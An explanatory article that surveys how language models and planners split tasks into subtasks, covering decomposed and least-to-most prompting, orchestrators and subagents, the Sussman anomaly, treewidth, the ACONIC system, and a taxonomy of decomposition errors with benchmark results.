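# Spurious task decomposition by language models: how it arises, how it is tested and how templates constrain it

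## Tasks, subtasks and the language models that split them

Task decomposition means breaking a task into smaller ones, solving those, and combining the results into an answer to the original. People do it with software projects and tax returns. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also do it, sometimes when a user asks and sometimes unprompted.

A simple example is the task of taking the third letter of every word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and joining the letters with spaces. It splits into three subtasks: listing the words, taking the third letter of each, and joining the letters. The letters are r, e and m, so the answer is "r e m".

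In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave tasks of this family to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. One prompt (the text a model receives as input) contained a few examples of how to split such a task. With this prompt, GPT-3 was the *decomposer*, which is whatever produces the subtasks. Each subtask then went to an *executor*, the model or tool that carries it out. The executors here were mostly GPT-3 again, with separate prompts and examples, but for other tasks Khot and colleagues also used an ordinary search engine. A small conventional program passed the results along. Joining the letters is the *recombination*, the step that turns subtask results into the final answer.

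GPT-3 was bad at finding the letter at a given position, so Khot and colleagues split that subtask again into numbering the letters and then looking up the number. How finely a task is split is called its *granularity*. The finer split helped here, and the system stayed close to 100% accuracy on strings of four and five words, while prompts that spelled out the same procedure in one run of text became less accurate as the strings grew.

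Subtasks also have an order. A *dependency graph* is a diagram with the subtasks as nodes and an arrow wherever one subtask depends on another's result. The graph for the letter task is a plain chain, although the three extractions in the middle do not depend on each other and could run at the same time. *Aegis* (2025), a study of failures in agents (language models that use tools in a loop), gives a more complex example. A customer writes "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option", which splits into four subtasks: get the user's profile, get the reservations, find the cheapest alternative flight, and change the reservation. The second depends on the first, and the fourth depends on both the second and the third.

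*EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for building agents on small models, formally defines decomposition as a mapping from a query to a pair (*S*, *G*). *S* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ} is a set of subtasks, and *G* is a directed acyclic graph of the dependencies among them, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its own start. The pair has no separate entry for how to combine the subtasks' results. The letter task doesn't need one, because joining is itself a subtask, but in general a decomposition needs a way to combine results as well as the subtasks and their dependencies.

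The decomposer can also be a person. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to use more computation on an answer, contrasts splits that people write in advance with splits that a model makes for each input. The first kind, such as the classic software sequence of design, coding, review and testing, is predictable but rigid. Decomposition templates, which are fixed patterns that limit the subtasks and dependencies a decomposer may produce, fall between the two.

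### Splitting first, or splitting along the way

*Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts decomposition methods by when they split the task. In a decomposition-first method, the decomposer lists every subtask before any executor starts. In an interleaved method, the decomposer produces one or two subtasks and waits for the results before deciding what comes next.

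*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a problem into subproblems before solving it. Suppose Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first lists the subproblems, starting with how many apples Anna has and ending, as always, with the original question. It then solves them in that order. Each new prompt includes the earlier questions and answers, so the model can use "Anna has 7" when it adds 5 and 7. Zhou and colleagues compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning without first listing subproblems. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, least-to-most prompting got 74.0% of the lists right and chain-of-thought prompting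 got 31.8%.

Decomposed Prompting is interleaved, meaning that the decomposer receives each answer before it writes the next subtask. It stops when it emits an end marker. Interleaving hardly matters for the letter task, whose three steps are easy to foresee, but it matters more for a question like "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The first subtask finds the maker of this roller coaster, Mack Rides, and the second finds where Mack Rides is based. A planner that writes every subtask in advance could have left a blank for the name, but it could not have planned for a search that returned two makers or none.

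According to Huang and colleagues, splitting the whole task first keeps the subtasks close to the original task, but one bad step can make the whole plan fail unless something revises it. Interleaving adapts to what happens, but over a long run the model may drift away from its original goal. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on five benchmarks with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and no method scored highest on all of them. A method that planned first and drew up a dependency graph had the highest average score and was best on HotpotQA (65.2%), a set of questions that need facts from several documents. An interleaved method was best at writing code (89.9%). On school mathematics, neither beat plain chain-of-thought. The best method depends less on the type of task than these figures suggest, because on a second coding benchmark, without a tool for running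 code, the interleaved method scored lower than chain-of-thought.

### What an isolated subtask cannot see

Systems also differ in how many times they call the model. A system can produce the list of subtasks, the work on each and the final answer in one call, as Zhou and colleagues did when they used least-to-most prompting on their mathematics problems. It can instead make a separate call for each subtask.

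Within a single call, the model can use the original question and everything it has written so far, but a separate call receives only what the system passes to it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses one function to build the prompt from the subtask's specification and input, and another to extract from the response what the next subtask should receive. The next call doesn't get the rest of the response. Some systems limit context on purpose. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, from the AI company Anthropic, each sub-question gets a fresh context so that the model cannot silently use hints in the original question.

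The same holds when the executors are agents. The model that assigns the work is then the *orchestrator*, and the model instances that receive it are *subagents*. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, lists what a subagent gets: its own standing instructions, its tools, usually a file of notes about the project, and the orchestrator's brief. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation, the results of the orchestrator's tool calls, or the orchestrator's standing instructions. If the orchestrator has learned which file holds the bug and leaves that out of the brief, the subagent has to find the file again. Only the subagent's final message travels back. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

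Isolating a subtask is harmless as long as the dependency graph is right and the brief includes whatever the subtask needs. In the letter task, for example, finding the third letter of "Simon" requires no knowledge of "Herbert" or "Alexander". If the graph is missing an arrow, a single call may cover up the gap because the model can pick up the missing fact from the text above, but with separate calls the model doesn't see that text.

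### From sub-questions to agents that delegate

Computer programs were splitting tasks into subtasks before chatbots existed. *Aegis* borrows its subtask graphs from hierarchical task networks, a method in automated planning, and Khot and colleagues trace their own approach to question-answering systems from 2016 onwards. Two of these, *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020) and *Text Modular Networks* (2020), trained models to turn one hard question into several easy ones. In 2022 prompting replaced training as the main approach. On SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "look thrice after jump" that a system must translate into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% accuracy with only 14 worked examples of translation, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. By 2025 systems were assigning subtasks to agents. Anthropic's *How we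 built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a research query among parallel subagents. When the brief was as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic thought at the time that most coding work had fewer parts that could run in parallel, but by 2026 coding agents were delegating too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, created an average of 134 subagents per task on the hardest tasks of one benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports 300 subagents as the deployment scale of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Subagents may also delegate, and Anthropic warns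 developers that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents.

### Spurious decomposition

A decomposition is *spurious* when its parts or dependencies do not match the structure of the problem, however plausible it reads. *Decomposed Prompting* contains a small example. The task described in the text is to take the first letter of every word, but the second of the three listed subtasks extracts the third letter. This is surely a slip, since the accompanying figure uses the first letter throughout, but it shows what a spurious decomposition from a model could look like. Every subtask is clear and easy and the steps fit together, so the error is visible only when they are compared with the task. They turn "Herbert Alexander Simon" into "r e m" instead of "H A S".

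The dependencies between subtasks can also fail to match the task, and this is harder to notice. In the airline example from *Aegis*, the graph does not make the search for a cheaper flight depend on the reservations. But the customer never says where tomorrow's flight goes. That information is presumably in the reservation. If so, the graph is missing an arrow, and an executor that searched without waiting for the reservation would not know which route to search for.

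"Spurious decomposition" is a working term for these mismatches, for which the field has no settled vocabulary. Bottman and Richardson observe in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* that question decomposition still lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation. The closest published terms each describe part of the problem.

*Text Modular Networks* uses the term "noisy decompositions" for splits that include parts that do not belong. In its example, a model asked when the 44th US President was born might generate the sub-question "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" That question is answerable, and even has the right answer, but the reference to Hawaii is irrelevant. Li and colleagues use "Missing Owner" for parts that nobody covers. In one of their cases, an orchestrator divided a software package among five subagents but assigned the core module to none of them, and the result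 passed no tests. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) distinguishes "missing dependencies" between subtasks from "spurious dependencies", which force one subtask to wait for another unnecessarily. It also uses "over-decomposition" and "under-decomposition" for splits that are too fine or too coarse.

Two more terms describe splitting that achieves nothing. "Pseudo-Concurrency", again from Li and colleagues, covers cases where many subagents run side by side while the work that decides the outcome is still done sequentially. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) uses "spurious parallelism" for cases where an orchestrator learns in training to launch many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, "pseudo-decompositions" are sets of sub-questions that an algorithm selects because their numerical representations add up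 to roughly that of the original question. Some of these sets are good decompositions, so the term is not a synonym for the other two.

*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) allows a "legal" decomposition to bring out the order and dependencies that the task already implies, but not to add assumptions, constraints or facts that the task does not entail. This rule excludes the Hawaii example but not the example of the missing core module, because leaving something out adds nothing.

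### Good splits that still fail

A wrong final answer does not prove that the split was spurious, because the executors may have failed to carry out a sound one. Li and colleagues describe an attempt by the agent Kimi Code to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The orchestrator wrote the shared code and then divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, giving each one its source files, the common interface and instructions to compare its output with the original program's. They judge this division reasonable. But the orchestrator assumed that subagents had two hours when the whole task had 40 minutes, and it waited for the entire batch to finish. Eighteen of the 20 subagents were still running at the deadline, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

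One way to tell the two apart is to grade the plan separately from the outcome. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) treats a high plan score with low execution success as a sign that execution is the problem. When Liu and colleagues varied decomposer and executor size independently on mathematics problems, a larger executor raised accuracy far more than a larger decomposer did.

Recombination can also fail, even when every part is right. In Zhou and colleagues' last-letter task, the model split the lists correctly every time and seldom got a letter wrong, but most errors came from joining the letters. Given "dte" from the first three words and "w" from the fourth, it answered "dte" instead of "dtew". On SCAN, seven of the 13 failures came from treating "after" as "and". For "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice", the model translated both halves correctly but kept them in the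 order they appear, although "after" means the second half comes first.

This last case is borderline. The order of the two halves is part of the problem's structure, and a decomposition includes a way to combine its results, so a decomposer that prescribed the wrong order would have produced a spurious decomposition. Here, though, the prompt included examples meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, including "after". The model misapplied the correct rule given in the prompt, so this is a failure of recombination.

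## What it takes for the parts to match the problem

A decomposition matches its problem when the parts are easier than the whole and correct work on them reliably produces a correct answer. Researchers have no agreed list of conditions for this, but five cover most of the failures they describe.

An order at a stationery shop illustrates all five. Pens cost $2, notebooks cost $3, and the shop takes 10% off any order over $20. What do 4 pens and 5 notebooks cost? The pens cost $8 and the notebooks $15, for a total of $23, which the discount reduces to $20.70.

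### Five conditions

First, the parts must suffice for the whole. Suppose subtask *i* has requirement *R*ᵢ and result *r*ᵢ, and *c* recombines the results. The parts suffice if *c*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) meets the original task's requirement *R* whenever every *r*ᵢ meets its own *R*ᵢ. A decomposer that lists "price the pens", "price the notebooks" and "add the two" fails this condition. All three results are right, but the final answer of $23 is wrong because no subtask deals with the discount. In formal mathematics a proof checker can test sufficiency, but for most tasks somebody has to judge it.

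Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because it only concerns what would follow if the parts succeeded. For example, the lemma 0 = 1 is sufficient to prove any theorem, but nobody can prove the lemma. So each part must also be valid and answerable, meaning that it makes sense, rests on no false assumption and has an answer that the executor can get. "Apply the customer's membership discount" fails this condition if the task never mentions a membership. A person would probably ask which membership, but a language model might make up a percentage, which the later steps would then use.

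The decomposition must also include the problem's actual dependencies. Suppose the two subtasks are "find the cost of the pens, with any discount" and "find the cost of the notebooks, with any discount", and the decomposer marks them as independent. Neither amount is over $20, so neither executor applies the discount, and the total is again $23. Both executors handled their subtasks sensibly, but the dependency graph is wrong because whether the pens are discounted depends on how many notebooks the customer buys.

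A needless part usually does less damage. If the decomposer adds "find out how many pages each notebook has", the answer may still come out as $20.70, but the extra step takes time and gives the later steps an irrelevant number. It isn't always obvious which parts are needless, though. The solution to a famous puzzle about stacking blocks depends on a part that looks redundant.

Finally, the hardest subtask must be easier than the whole problem. Splitting a problem into "work out the total cost of the order" and "write it with a dollar sign" meets the other four conditions but doesn't make the problem easier, because the first subtask is the original problem. A subtask's difficulty depends on the executor. Finding the third letter of a word was hard for GPT-3, but a one-line program can do it easily.

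### Why more than one split can be right

The conditions restrict how the parts relate to the whole, but more than one set of parts can satisfy them. For instance, once it is clear that the stationery order is over $20, one can take 10% off each price first. Pens then cost $1.80 and notebooks $2.70, so the order comes to $7.20 plus $13.50, which is $20.70 again. The subtasks and intermediate numbers differ from those of the first method, but both methods are correct. Both include a step that compares the whole order with $20 before the discount is applied, and a split without that step would be wrong.

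### The Sussman anomaly

Researchers in automated planning ran into undeclared dependencies in the early 1970s. They often tested programs in the blocks world, where a program moves toy blocks one at a time. In the best-known problem, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The obvious split has two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". They suffice, because the tower is finished once both hold, and each is easier than the whole. But a planner that takes the shortest route to one subgoal before it considers the other will have to undo the first to reach the second, whichever it starts with.

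Suppose it starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and A onto B. Now it has to put B on C, but A is on B. So it takes A off again, which undoes the first subgoal, then moves B onto C and puts A back on B, for a total of five moves.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner puts B on C, but C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of the pile. To free A, it has to take B off again and move C to the table. If it then puts A on B, it reaches the same position as after two moves in the first attempt and needs three more moves, for a total of seven.

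The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move clears A for the subgoal "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third returns to "A on B". The planner misses this plan because the plan has to interleave work on the two subgoals.

The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER kept a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none applied (Sussman, 1973, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*). HACKER first treated subgoals as independent and called debugging routines when they clashed. Tate (1975) traces how it handled the subgoals "A on B" and "B on C". HACKER kept track of the goals it had achieved, so it detected that "A on B" no longer held and reversed the order of the subgoals. This led to a second clash, which HACKER allowed.

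One response was to change the planner. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a partial ordering of actions, so the planner did not have to commit early to an order for the subgoals. A dependency graph also leaves the order open wherever it has no arrow.

Another response is to change the subgoals. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, pointed out that the clash comes from the choice of subgoals and is not inherent in the blocks world. If the decomposer adds "C on the table", the planner can build from the bottom up, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without undoing an earlier step. The extra subgoal is redundant as a description of the finished tower, since with only three blocks C can only be on the table, but without it nothing makes the planner move C first.

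Sussman's problem is easy to solve. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* describes a simple planner that finds the shortest plan for any basic blocks-world problem without a "deadlock", a different kind of clash between goals. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the problem's size. Sussman's problem has no deadlock, so all the difficulty came from the way planners split it.

### Subgoals that stay solved

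Korf calls a set of subgoals *serialisable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one it has already achieved. The tower's subgoals are serialisable in bottom-up order. Independence is a stronger property, because independent subgoals can be achieved in any order and work on one does not affect the others.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates independence with a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations. A blind search would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 500 in all. The steps "set the first dial, set the second dial" describe the solution equally well for both safes, but they only help with the faulty one, because on the other the thief can't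 tell when a subtask is finished.

In Rubik's Cube, by contrast, the natural subgoals are to put each small piece in its place, but all the published methods that Korf knew of disturb pieces that are already correct. Korf also tested whether the number of correct pieces measures progress, using a program that computed the true distance to the solution for all 3,674,160 positions of the smaller 2×2×2 cube. Neither this number nor three similar measures correlated positively with being closer to the solution, and the positions that scored closest to the solved cube were further from it than average. The number of finished subgoals can therefore be useless as a measure of progress.

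The definition has two loopholes. A planner can take the main goal as its only subgoal, so there is never an earlier subgoal to undo. It can also make every subgoal "get one move closer to the solution". These subgoals are serialisable too, but according to Korf's *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (1982), exhaustive search was the only known way to measure the distance from an arbitrary position. Both loopholes fail the fifth condition because they leave the whole difficulty inside a subtask.

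Korf avoided this problem with *macros*, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb finished pieces but restore them by the end and put one more piece in place. His program needed 238 macros for the full cube, each one to sixteen moves long, and learned them in about 15 minutes. With macros as its basic steps, it could achieve the original subgoals one after another. Whether subgoals fit a problem therefore depends partly on what the executor can do in one step.

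Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines a number, called width, that bounds how hard a planning problem is. The running time of their search procedure grows exponentially with width. Many standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single condition. When the goal has several conditions, the same procedure splits it into a series of subgoals (serialisation) and then solves them.

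### Weak links between parts

Few real tasks split into independent parts as cleanly as opening the clicking safe does. Simon described a common middle case, the *nearly decomposable* system, in which the links between parts are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later it is almost even within each room, although the rooms still differ, and after several days it is almost even throughout the building. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. In a table of these rates that lists each room's cubicles together, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside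 the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

In such a system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

This suggests that a decomposer should divide a problem where its parts interact weakly, as rooms do through their walls, and keep closely connected parts together. One executor then needs only a summary of another's work, which is all an orchestrator gets when a subagent returns only its final message. If closely connected parts are split, each executor needs the details of the other's work. Even a good division does not make the parts independent, because weak interactions can still shape the final result, as heat leaking slowly through the walls determines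 the rooms' final temperature over several days.

Simon also noticed that outlines tend to lose links between a detail in one part and a detail in another, because an outline shows only the relations among the main parts and the relations within each part. A list of subtasks is an outline in this sense, and the same loss can occur when a system splits a long text and processes the pieces separately.

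Nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, but Simon thought they were common in nature. He argued from evolution that complex things form faster out of stable smaller ones. But he left open how much of the hierarchy we see is really in the world and how much appears only because we overlook what isn't hierarchic. The same doubt applies to a decomposer that produces a tidy hierarchy for every task, because it may be leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

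### Constraint graphs and treewidth

Some problems have a structure that can be stated exactly. A *constraint satisfaction problem* consists of a finite set *X* of variables, a domain *D* of possible values for each variable, and a set *R* of constraints on the values that variables can take together. A solution gives every variable a value without violating any constraint.

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind least-to-most prompting) uses the example of an agent that schedules meetings. Alice needs to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She is free in the morning in one office and in the afternoon in another. Charlie can meet her at either time and place, but Bob can only meet her in the afternoon.

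The obvious split has one subtask per meeting. The executor for Charlie's meeting finds two slots that suit both Alice and Charlie, and either is a correct answer to its subtask. But the only schedule that works is Charlie in the morning and Bob in the afternoon, so the split succeeds only if the executor happens to pick the morning. If it picks the afternoon, Alice has no time left for Bob, or she has two meetings at once if the executors worked in parallel.

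Zhou and colleagues encode the problem with a yes-or-no variable for each person, time and place. A simpler version has one variable per meeting, with *b* for the time of Bob's and *c* for the time of Charlie's. *b* has to be "afternoon", *c* can be "morning" or "afternoon", and the constraint between them is *b* ≠ *c*. The *constraint graph* has a node for each variable and a line between any two that occur in the same constraint, so here a single line joins *b* and *c*. Unlike the lines in a dependency graph, this one has no arrow, because neither meeting has to be scheduled first. But a scheduler can't safely choose a time for Charlie's meeting without considering Bob's.

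A *tree decomposition* groups the variables into overlapping sets, known as bags, and connects the bags into a tree. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every constraint, some bag contains all of its variables.
- For every variable, the bags that contain it form a connected part of the tree.

The first condition rules out the bad split of Alice's meetings, because some bag has to contain both *b* and *c*. Suppose Bob must also meet a fourth person, Erin, at time *e*. Bob can't be in two meetings at once, so *b* ≠ *e*, but the meetings at *c* and *e* have nobody in common. The bags {*c*, *b*} and {*b*, *e*} meet both conditions. One executor can schedule Alice's two meetings and another can schedule Bob's two, as long as they agree on *b*.

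An impossible problem shows why the second condition is needed. Three people, *x*, *y* and *z*, must all work different shifts, but there are only two shifts. Suppose the bags are {*x*, *y*}, {*y*, *z*} and {*z*, *x*}, connected in a row, so that each constraint is covered by a bag. The first executor puts *x* on the early shift and *y* on the late one, the second keeps *y* late and puts *z* early, and the third keeps *z* early and puts *x* late. Each bag is consistent and neighbouring bags agree on the person they share, yet *x* is on both shifts. The second condition rules out this arrangement because *x* is in the two outer bags but not in the middle one. A valid tree decomposition needs a bag with all three people, and no assignment within that bag satisfies every constraint.

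When both conditions hold and the bags' solutions agree on the variables they share, those solutions merge into a solution of the whole problem. If an executor settles on one solution for its bag, a neighbouring bag may have no solution that agrees with it, so standard algorithms pass along every combination of shared values that is still possible.

A single bag with all the variables also meets both conditions, but it is as useless as taking the main goal as the only subgoal. What matters is how small the largest bag can be. The *treewidth* of a graph *G* is

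tw(*G*) = min over all tree decompositions of (size of the largest bag) − 1.

The chain of meetings *c*–*b*–*e* has treewidth 1, and adding more meetings to the end would not change that. The problem with three shift workers has treewidth 2. If each of *n* variables shares a constraint with every other, the treewidth is *n* − 1, and the largest bag contains all *n* variables however the problem is split. Treewidth is only a rough measure of how hard the hardest part is, since a large bag with loose constraints may be easy to solve. Several tree decompositions can reach the same minimum width, so even by this measure there is often more than one right way to split a problem.

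### ACONIC: splitting along the constraints

Zhou and colleagues built a system called ACONIC, which uses a tree decomposition to choose what a language model sees at each step. They tested it on two benchmarks, one of which, SAT-Bench, consists of logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a formula made of clauses, a story that expresses the same conditions, and a key that links the two. An ordinary mathematics package computed the tree decomposition, which groups the variables into overlapping sets called bags. The model then assigned values to the variables over several rounds. When its assignment violated a clause, ACONIC found the bag containing that clause's variables and showed the model only the clauses in that bag. In the chain-of-thought baseline, the model saw every clause. The model received the full story in both cases, so the test isolates the effect of a shorter list of clauses.

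Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted a random half of the puzzles, and the share it solved rose from 49.3% to 58.1%. Llama-3-70B attempted all of them, and its share rose from 21.5% to 36.5%. Both models improved substantially, but they date from 2024, so the percentages are little guide to what current models can do. The two measures of structure also predicted failure. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models could handle a higher treewidth only if the puzzle had fewer bags, and ACONIC raised this limit.

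ACONIC's gain in accuracy nearly disappears against a stronger baseline, Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and keeps the most promising. Llama solved 34.8% with Tree of Thoughts, only 1.7 points less than with ACONIC. But ACONIC used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). On a sample that Zhou and colleagues spread evenly over treewidths and numbers of bags, ACONIC used an average of about 19,000 tokens and Tree of Thoughts about 210,000. Their accuracies were 29.27% and 26.82%, which would fit a sample of 41 puzzles, in which case ACONIC solved just one more. On the same sample, a generic divide-and-conquer method that did not use the constraint graph was exactly as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting and used more than five times as many tokens.

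In the other benchmark, Spider, the model writes a database query to answer a question posed in English. The graph's nodes are the database's tables, and its lines are the links between them. One question mentions only singers and concerts, but the query also needs a third table that records who sang where. ACONIC showed the model the tables in one bag at a time, collected a piece of the query for each bag, and had a final agent merge the pieces. Accuracy was 56.09%, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts with all the tables in view. Zhou and colleagues do not name the model. ACONIC also dropped irrelevant tables before it started, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from the tree decomposition.

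In both tests, the structure was given in advance. SAT-Bench provides the formula and the key, Spider provides the tables and their links, and a conventional program does the splitting. The results therefore show that a model can benefit from a split that follows the constraints, but they don't show that it could find such a split by itself. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint solver could solve the SAT-Bench problems directly and a simple path-finding algorithm could handle the Spider tasks, and they do not claim that ACONIC is better than existing solutions.

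They also note that many practical problems can't be fully written as constraints, because the question is ambiguous, the effects of the agent's actions are unclear, or the context is too fuzzy to write down. The airline customer who asked for "the cheapest option" did not say whether a stopover was acceptable or whether the new flight still had to leave tomorrow. Someone has to decide this before the constraint graph can be built. If they guess wrong, the graph will describe a trip the customer didn't want, even though its tree decomposition may be valid.

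## The ways a model's decomposition goes wrong

The mismatches researchers describe fall into roughly seven kinds. Xu and Wang (2025) recorded clear examples of several in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They asked language models questions about a table of items, and the models had to answer with a series of steps, each calling one of ten functions. One function keeps the items whose value in some column exceeds a given number, another keeps the top *k* items, and a third finds the *k*th-largest value.

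### Seven kinds of mismatch

The simplest mistake is to omit a step. One question required the model to filter a table for certain items and then calculate a value from them. The model skipped the filtering and used the whole table, so its answer was wrong even though the calculation itself was sensible.

A model can also invent a part. Another question required the model to filter a table it had already filtered once. The model instead applied the second filter to the full table, then called a function named *f6* to combine the two results. No function in the language combines tables, and the real *f6* picks out a single row. In mathematics, the invented part may be a false lemma.

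False independence means the dependency graph is missing an arrow. One question had three steps: take the top 512 items by one attribute, find the 345th-largest value of a second attribute among them, and select from the whole table the items whose third attribute exceeds that value. The model looked for the 345th-largest value in the whole table and took the top 512 only at the end. All three steps are present, but the second no longer depends on the first. Arrows can also connect the wrong steps. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a plan produces a poster and a chart, then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Every step reads well, so the error is visible only when one follows the files from step to step.

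The opposite mistake, false dependence, makes one subtask wait for another unnecessarily. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a task in which two trucks had to drive to their targets in parallel. Models correctly planned two parallel subtasks at first, but after a checking tool reported a possible collision, they sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. The tool accepted the new plan, which was safe but broke the original instruction. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* explains why such errors are hard to catch. An unnecessary dependency leaves a valid graph that only takes longer to run, whereas a missing one gives a step incomplete input, so its output may fail a check.

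A decomposition can also restate the whole task as one of its parts. *OrchestraBench* (2026) uses arithmetic tasks of the form (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), which split naturally into three steps. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the expression as a single step. It still got every answer right because the arithmetic was easy, but there were no separate steps to delegate or check.

Excessive splitting is harder to define. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans from models with plans based on human annotations. Where the human plan had one step for adding the highest-rated activity to a wish list, a model wrote two, one for opening the activity's page and one for clicking the wish-list button. This split is excessive only if the executor could have done both at once. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* deliberately gives each call a single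 step. This makes every step a point of failure, but it also lets the system detect and correct errors at each one.

Finally, a part may need context that its executor doesn't have. In one of Xu and Wang's cases, the model stored a result as *view_1*, but the next step referred to *value_1*, which didn't exist. A sub-question in plain English has the same defect if it refers to something that appears only in the original question.

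### What Xu and Wang measured

Xu and Wang use "decomposition" in an unusual sense, to mean inferring what each function does from worked examples. Their "composition" means combining the functions into steps that answer a new question, which is much closer to splitting a task into subtasks.

The test used six graph shapes with four nodes each. Placing functions at the nodes in every way that fitted gave 323 programs, and templates turned each one into an English question. The prompt included three worked examples that together used every function the model needed. In a second condition, it also included the simplest possible example of each function, so the model no longer had to infer what the functions did.

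If *P*dc is the accuracy in the first condition and *P*c the accuracy in the second, the error from combining functions is 100 − *P*c, and the extra error from having to infer them is *P*c − *P*dc. All the figures are percentages:

| Model | *P*dc | *P*c | Error from combining | Extra error from inferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.02 | 98.76 | 1.24 | 7.74 |
| GPT-4o | 81.42 | 94.74 | 5.26 | 13.31 |
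| Mistral-large | 76.78 | 95.98 | 4.02 | 19.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.92 | 90.71 | 9.29 | 15.79 |
| DeepSeek-2.5 | 68.73 | 86.69 | 13.31 | 17.96 |

Every model lost more accuracy from inferring functions than from combining them. Xu and Wang conclude that models are worse at decomposition than at composition. But decomposition ordinarily means choosing and connecting the steps, which the models did fairly well, so in that sense the result supports almost the opposite conclusion.

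Across the five models, Xu and Wang counted 348 errors in 1,615 answers in the harder condition. In 254 of them, the models gave the right inputs to the wrong function, which is like sending a sound subtask to the wrong tool. Another 25 errors were invented functions, 17 were redundant steps and 16 were wrong variable names. Only seven were omissions, and 29 were steps with the wrong order or dependencies, so the models left out or misconnected steps in about 2% of answers. However, these questions state their structure in full and need only four steps, which makes them easier to split than most real tasks.

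### Examples, names and irrelevant tools

Xu and Wang also changed the examples in the prompt. In the original test, 70% of the questions had a graph that matched none of the three examples. In one variant every question had at least one matching example, and in another none did. GPT-4o answered 86.69% of the questions correctly with a match and 79.26% without. All five models did better with a match, by 4.65 (Claude) to 12.69 (DeepSeek) percentage points.

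The questions were the same in both variants, so the examples caused the difference. It is plausible that the models copied the examples' structure, but this test doesn't establish it. If they had, their wrong answers should often have had the same graph as one of the examples. Xu and Wang found all six of their error types among the additional errors, which could just mean that an unfamiliar structure makes the whole task harder.

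Misleading names reduced accuracy much more. In one variant, the function that keeps the top *k* items was named *bottom_k*, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.42% to 52.94%. Another variant swapped functions' usual names, which lowered accuracy to 44.27%. Adding a simple example of each function raised these scores to 87.00% and 84.52%, respectively. Most of the additional errors came from writing a function's natural name instead of its assigned one. Xu and Wang infer that the names mainly affected what the models wrote, not how they reasoned. If so, models given misleading names mostly choose good subtasks but send them to the wrong executor. Xu and Wang hypothesize that the models' training to predict likely text conflicts with the examples in the prompt.

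Irrelevant tools also make planning worse. *Agent Planning Benchmark* added between two and ten tools that resembled the useful ones but didn't help with the task. When GPT-5 had to write a complete plan in advance, its share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. The drop was only 6.7 points when it planned a few actions at a time and could see earlier results. The scores of several weaker models barely changed, though they got few complete plans right even without the added tools. The benchmark grades the choice of tools together with the plan, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from splitting the task badly.

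### Familiar outlines and missing practice

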